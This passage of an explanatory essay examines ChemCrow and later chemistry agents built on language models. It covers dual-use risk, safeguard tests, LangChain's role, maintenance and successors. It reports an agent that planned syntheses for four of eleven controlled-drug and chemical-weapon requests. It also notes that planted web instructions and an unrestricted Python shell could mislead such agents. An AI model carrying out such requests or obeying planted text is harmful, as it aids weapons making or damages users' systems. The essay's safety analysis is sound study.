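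The disagreement is largely about what ChemCrow's user could have done without it. ChemCrow saves some time for a trained chemist who already knows the programs, but it gives someone who couldn't have operated them access to chemistry that GPT-4 alone gets wrong. Yu and colleagues measured a gain in predicting reaction products that shows how large this second benefit can be, at least on harmless questions.

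OpenAI had published an example of the same effect before the first preprint. The *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023), OpenAI's account of the model's risks, describes how a red-teamer connected GPT-4 to tools for searching papers, finding similar molecules, checking whether suppliers sold them and planning syntheses. With these tools, GPT-4 found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The company chose a harmless starting point and noted that somebody could do the same with a dangerous compound. It did not name the tester, but White's recollections fit the description closely.

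This is fairly direct evidence that a combination of tools can do something the model cannot do reliably by itself. It is weaker evidence about the journal version's claim, which compares the combination with the separate tools. OpenAI did not report how much time or training a person would have needed to do the same search by hand.

Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes of Carnegie Mellon University tested the safeguards more systematically in *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023). Their agent also used GPT-4 with search and laboratory tools. According to an extract on the security site CISO2CISO, they gave it compounds from the two strictest US schedules of controlled drugs and from a list of known chemical weapons, using several kinds of chemical name. They wanted to see whether the agent would go on to detailed analysis and planning.

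The agent offered a synthesis for four of the 11 requests and refused seven. In five of the refusals, it first searched the web and refused only after reading about the substance. This is worrying because those refusals depended on what the search happened to return. A fixed list avoids this problem for the substances on it, which is a good argument for ChemCrow's hard-coded check.

However, eleven requests are a small sample, and the test measured whether the agent would cooperate, not whether its plans would have worked. It also does not show how much the tools contributed, which would require a comparison with GPT-4 alone on the same requests.

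This evidence supports the journal version's claim for skilled users but casts doubt on it for unskilled ones. A better test would give one group of non-experts the separate programs and another group the agent, then compare how far each gets with a harmless but unfamiliar synthesis. Neither the ChemCrow paper nor the two studies from 2023 includes such a test. Practical skill would limit both groups, because even with a correct plan they would still have to obtain the ingredients and do the laboratory work.

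The comparison with separate tools may also matter less as models improve. White tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024 and told The Cognitive Revolution that it came close to completing some ambitious plans but got stuck on individual steps. He said it was "still not there" in chemistry and expected later models to need less help from tools. A model that can do the chemistry itself needs its own safeguards, regardless of the program it is used in.

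### Safeguards outside the agent

One approach is to put a separate guard between the user and the scientific software. *Control Risk for Potential Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in Science* (He et al., 2023) describes such a system, SciGuard, which is itself an agent based on a language model. It assesses each request against safety rules and information about the substances involved, then decides how to respond. On a set of harmful requests, SciGuard gave the least harmful responses of the systems compared, and it performed no worse on harmless requests. The result on harmless requests is important because a guard that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones. SciGuard's developers designed the test themselves, as ChemCrow's developers did for its first evaluation.

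Tang and colleagues argue in *Risks of AI scientists* (2025) that no single layer of protection is enough. They recommend regulating the people who develop and use scientific agents, aligning the agents themselves, and having the agents take account of feedback from their surroundings. ChemCrow has elements of alignment in its prompted safety rules, and of environmental feedback in the tool results that can stop a run. It has little regulation of developers and users beyond IBM's control over its robot.

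White also worked on a safeguard that is applied much earlier, to the data. He, Quintina Campbell and Jonathan Herington posted *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* in April 2023, the same month as the first ChemCrow preprint. They worried that somebody could train a model on published toxicity data and use it to find new poisons. They proposed adding random errors to the sensitive part of a dataset and leaving the rest accurate, so that a model trained on it would be useful for ordinary work but unreliable where it could do harm. In their tests this worked with three kinds of model, from simple least-squares fitting to a neural network that takes molecular structures as input. Leaving out the sensitive data was often enough. Neither method helps with data that are already public, and both make the dataset less useful to people who study toxicity for good reasons.

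Language model developers have added their own safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers in real time and block those that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July 2025, OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a browser and other tools, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and added monitoring and stricter controls.

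Such filters address part of the problem that White found in 2022. An agent like ChemCrow sends its requests and tool results to a model on the developer's servers, where a filter can check the whole exchange even if the model fails to refuse. Changing the agent's code does not remove the filter. But the filter covers only traffic that reaches the developer, which excludes chemistry programs that people run directly and agents built on a model that runs on the user's own computer.

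## Did LangChain make it easier for academics to build such agents?

LangChain probably made agents like ChemCrow easier to build by giving laboratories a working agent loop and a standard way to attach software to it. But it did not supply the chemistry programs, the robot or a language model good enough to use them. The ChemCrow team had all three by early 2023, so their success is weak evidence of how a group with less access to them would have fared.

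### What a laboratory could reuse

SMILES2Weight is a good example of the work LangChain saved. RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit, already calculates a molecule's weight from its SMILES string. To give an agent this ability, a developer writes a Python function that passes the string to RDKit and returns the weight, then adds a name and a plain description of the function. LangChain handles the rest of the integration, so the developer does not have to change the agent's loop or the other tools.

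Bran and colleagues write that their toolset can grow "very easily", and they designed ChemCrow so that others could adapt it by adding new tools. The toolset grew quickly in the spring of 2023, which fits this claim. But the number of tools does not show how long each one took, or how long the same team would have needed without LangChain.

Some tools needed far more than a short function. The table compares six of them, based on the descriptions in the journal version.

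| Tool | What does the main work | What the team needed besides LangChain |
|---|---|---|
| Python shell | LangChain's standard tool | Nothing |
| SMILES2Weight | RDKit | A function that calls RDKit |
| SMILES2Price | Chemspace's price service | Access to Chemspace, and a check that the molecule is for sale |
| LitSearch | PaperQA, White's package for questions about papers | Papers to search, and OpenAI's service for turning text into vectors |
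| NameRXN | NextMove's reaction classifier | Commercial software |
| ReactionExecute | IBM's planner and robot | Access to the robot, and a loop to correct rejected procedures |

LangChain saved the most work on the items at the top of the table. For those at the bottom, the hard part was getting access to IBM's robot and making its procedures valid, which no general framework could have done.

Researchers in other fields could also start with tools that others had already connected to LangChain. Its catalogue now includes PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, along with several search engines and a tool that lets an agent ask a human questions. LangChain also provides a common interface to models from different companies, so academics with small budgets can try a cheaper or open model without rewriting their whole program.

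LangChain became popular. In about late summer 2025, Ecosyste.ms recorded 114,487 GitHub stars for it and 18,779 forks, which are copies that other developers make to work on. A star is only a bookmark, though, and these figures cover all developers, not just academics. They show that people found LangChain worth trying, but not that they would have failed to build their agents without it.

### Was the framework the hard part?

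ChemCrow's agent design came from the ReAct and MRKL papers, not from LangChain. A basic version of the agent loop is short enough that a competent programmer could have written one, but it would have needed a lot of testing, since even LangChain's version broke when a model left a line out of its output.

Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes built a comparable agent, which they later called Coscientist, at about the same time. *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023) describes it as combining several language models with tools for searching the web, reading documents and running code. The team applied it to the synthesis of ibuprofen and to the Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions, two standard ways of joining carbon atoms. Bran and colleagues discuss a parallel project that takes a similar approach and focuses on cloud laboratories, which run experiments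 that users submit over the internet.

Coscientist is evidence against LangChain's importance if its builders wrote their own loop, because that would mean a capable academic group could manage without the framework. If they used a framework, the case resembles ChemCrow's. Either way, GPT-4 is an obvious common cause, since both agents relied on it and appeared soon after OpenAI released it in March 2023. The cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo often failed to keep to the format that LangChain's loop required, so a better framework alone would not have been enough.

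Bran and colleagues blame chemistry's low level of automation on its experimental nature, a lack of data and the narrow scope of the available software. LangChain makes it easier for people who can write some Python to connect programs, but it can't produce missing data or make a weak reaction predictor accurate.

After ChemCrow, White co-wrote *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024), which gives a similar list of key challenges: data quality and integration, the difficulty of interpreting models, and the need for standard benchmarks. A shortage of software for running agents is not on the list. That could mean it was never a serious obstacle, or that LangChain and its competitors had largely removed it by then.

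LangChain probably saved an experienced team some weeks of programming at most. It may have mattered more to a small group with one useful chemistry program and no experience of language models, which could copy an existing example and replace the tools. This is a judgement based on how the software works, since nobody in the ChemCrow project measured the time saved. A real test would compare similar laboratories building the same agent with and without a framework.

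### The costs of depending on it

LangChain changed quickly. By mid-April 2023, about six months after its launch, it had reached version 0.0.142, or roughly five releases a week. A research group that built on it had to keep up with the new releases or stay on an old version.

ChemCrow's developers set a minimum version of LangChain in one release and pinned part of it in another, according to release notes reproduced on the *Chemcrow* page of Safety CLI, a service that checks Python packages for vulnerabilities. Version 0.3.11 of the public package required LangChain 0.0.234 or later, to make ChemCrow work with its web interface. Version 0.3.17 pinned langchain_core, a package containing LangChain's basic parts. Pinning fixes the version that a program installs so that a later change cannot break it, but the program also misses later improvements until somebody updates the pin.

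ChemCrow would have needed some maintenance even if its developers had written their own agent loop instead of using LangChain. In version 0.3.18, for example, they removed a search tool because it was failing and rewrote most of the code that connects ChemCrow to IBM's reaction service.

PaperQA, the package behind ChemCrow's literature search, provides clearer evidence of a drawback specific to LangChain. Its developers removed LangChain from the required software in version 4 because, according to PyPI's *PaperQA* page, LangChain "no longer supports pickling", Python's usual method of saving an object so that a program can load it later. PaperQA uses pickling to save a collection of papers together with the vectors calculated from them, which avoids the time and money needed to calculate the vectors again.

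The change also made PaperQA simpler, especially its prompts. Users could still choose models through LangChain, but PaperQA now left the model connection out of what it saved, so users had to restore it after loading a collection. The developers had found that a general framework could make a specialised program harder to maintain, even though the framework's list of supported models remained useful.

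In version 5, PaperQA's developers moved to LiteLLM, a library that gives programs access to models from many companies and controls how fast they send requests, according to the project notes reproduced by Socket, a software security company. LiteLLM does a narrower job than LangChain, so the developers kept control of the rest of their program without having to write a separate connection for every model.

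Results from these agents are also difficult to reproduce, although LangChain is only part of the reason. Bran and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to closed models accessed over the internet, which researchers have little control over. They suggest open models as a possible solution, though these may not reason as well. To repeat an old run, a researcher needs the same model, the same version of LangChain and outside services that still return the same answers, so a paper that lists only the model leaves out much of the necessary information.

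Ready-made tools can also introduce security risks. LangChain made it easy to add a Python shell, so a researcher could add one without considering those risks. Without further limits, the code that GPT-4 runs in ChemCrow's Python shell can do whatever the surrounding program has permission to do, including deleting files or sending data elsewhere. The agent also reads websites and papers, some of which could contain instructions intended to mislead it. A laboratory can reduce these risks by running the code in an isolated environment with no access to passwords or important files.

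### LangChain in 2026

LangChain's developers have since reorganised it. Version 1.0, released in October 2025, introduced a new standard function for creating agents and moved older features into a separate package called langchain-classic. A program written in the style of 2023 may therefore need changes to run on the current version (1.4.6 as of October 2026). The company also develops LangGraph, a library for long-running agents that have to keep track of their progress. This suits scientific work better than a single conversation does, since a calculation or an experiment can take days.

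Updates still arrive often. Releasebot's *LangChain Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists one from 19 November for the package that connects LangChain to the model service OpenRouter. The new version needs at least Python 3.11 and langchain-core 1.8.3, so users of Python 3.10 have to stay on the previous series. This is routine maintenance, as Python 3.10 had reached the end of its support, but a student who returns to an agent after a year may find that it no longer installs cleanly.

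FutureHouse, where White became head of science, developed its own agent software. *Aviary* (2024) presents a set of environments, three of them scientific, in which language agents can practise tasks, along with a companion library called LDP. A major aim was to train agents, whereas ChemCrow had used GPT-4 without further training. In one method, expert iteration, the agent attempts many problems, and the developers train its model on the successful attempts, then repeat the process.

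This training worked well with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The trained agents matched or exceeded both humans and the leading models of the time on LitQA2, a set of questions about scientific papers, at much lower cost. For a university laboratory, this may matter more than an easier way to connect tools, because it reduces dependence on an expensive closed model, though training an agent takes more skill than wrapping a function.

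### ChemCrow's successor

FutureHouse put a version of ChemCrow online in May 2025 under the name Phoenix. In *FutureHouse Platform*, Skarlinski, Nadolski and colleagues (2025) call it an experimental "deployment of ChemCrow". They had tested it less thoroughly than the platform's other three agents and warned that it might make more mistakes. Phoenix could check whether a compound was new, find its price, predict a reaction and advise whether to make or buy a molecule. In the first preprint, ChemCrow had given the wrong make-or-buy advice for atorvastatin.

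White and eight co-authors also wrote in the announcement, "It is very difficult for scientists to maintain their own agent deployments". FutureHouse was launching a service that would do this maintenance for them, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but the comment fits the release notes of ChemCrow and PaperQA. LangChain made it easier to build a first version of an agent, but scientists still had to keep it working.

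Phoenix now appears to be called Molecules. It belongs to Edison Scientific, whose *Overview* describes the company as FutureHouse's commercial spinout. Edison Scientific's *molecules an ai agent for chemistry* dates the agent's introduction to May 2025, the month Phoenix launched, and the guide to Molecules still has "phoenix" in its web address. The agent builds on ChemCrow, can write code, and has over 30 tools, including toxicity predictors and retrosynthesis planners.

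Edison Scientific's *Best Practices for Interacting with Edison Molecules* advises users to identify molecules by a SMILES string, CAS number or systematic name, clearly enough that a chemist in the field would know which one they mean. This is more precise than the famous request for an insect repellent. Laurent, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), including Sam Cox and White from the ChemCrow team, explain in *Performance of our Platform Agents* that Edison's specialised agents, such as Molecules, form the core of Kosmos, the company's main research agent.

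### Adding chemistry to a general agent

By 2026, a laboratory could skip much of the work that LangChain had made easier. General agents such as Google's Antigravity already have an agent loop and can run code, so a developer only has to supply the specialist knowledge as a skill. Google defines skills as a lightweight, open format for adding specialised knowledge and workflows to an agent.

A simple example is Google DeepMind's PubChem skill, which combines written instructions with a Python script that queries the database, as reproduced in skills.sh's *pubchem database* (2026). The instructions cover how to set up the software and when the agent should point the user to PubChem's terms of use. The script handles the awkward format of the replies, so the model does not have to write new code for every search. A LangChain tool also pairs a description with a function, but the skill needs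 no purpose-built chemistry agent around it.

In November 2026, Tsangalidou and colleagues demonstrated the approach on the lung cancer drugs crizotinib and lorlatinib. Park (2026), in *Google, Antigravity용 Cheminformatics Skills 출시* ("Google launches Cheminformatics Skills for Antigravity"), gives a detailed account in Korean. The task was rigidification, in which chemists add a bond to a flexible molecule to hold it in the shape that binds to its target. Crizotinib has five main bonds that can rotate, while lorlatinib, a similar molecule, effectively has none because of its ring structure.

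The agent collected compounds from papers and patents, trained models to predict their potency, designed new ring-shaped molecules and proposed ways to make them. This took about an hour, while Google DeepMind considers several days normal. As in ChemCrow, the language model planned the work and interpreted the results, while RDKit and similar programs did the molecular calculations. The skills also contained advice on good practice, such as training a model on older compounds and testing it on newer ones, which is closer to how chemists would use it.

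The potency models were weak. Park reports their scores on molecules held back from training as R² values, which compare a model's errors with those of always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The four models scored 0.38, 0.26, 0.20 and −0.16, so the last did worse than guessing the average. Each test used only 15 to 17 molecules, so the scores are uncertain as well as low. Google DeepMind presents the designs as hypotheses for laboratory testing. The skills made the work faster and easier to start but could not make up for the lack of data.

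Academics also depend on Google for access. As of 4 November, Park had found the PubChem skill and a similar one for ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, in the public collection, but not the RDKit-based skills from the demonstration. Google was offering 10,000 scientists six months of free use at the highest usage level. After that, a laboratory would have to pay or accept lower limits. LangChain itself is free, although the models people use with it often are not.

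Other developers are trying to help institutions share the work of connecting tools to agents. *SCP* (2025) proposes a common protocol for scientific agents, with a platform of more than 1,600 tools and other resources. The protocol also covers registering, monitoring and archiving experiments, which should help with reproducibility. If enough laboratories adopted it, a research group could connect a program once and make it available to many agents.

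Purpose-built chemistry agents may still have an advantage on large jobs. ChemCrow's loop adds every tool result to the model's input, which becomes slow and expensive with thousands of molecules. *El Agente Fármaco* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes a drug-discovery agent that stores its results in a database and retrieves only what it needs for the next decision. One request can start calculations for a whole collection of molecules, without the model having to decide on each one separately.

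On 22 tasks, Fármaco had a higher average score than either plain tool calls or Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, and it typically processed less text. However, a language model graded the answers, and the ChemCrow team had found such grading untrustworthy where factual accuracy matters. Current models know far more chemistry than GPT-4 did, but grading by expert chemists would still better show whether a specialised agent is worth the extra work.
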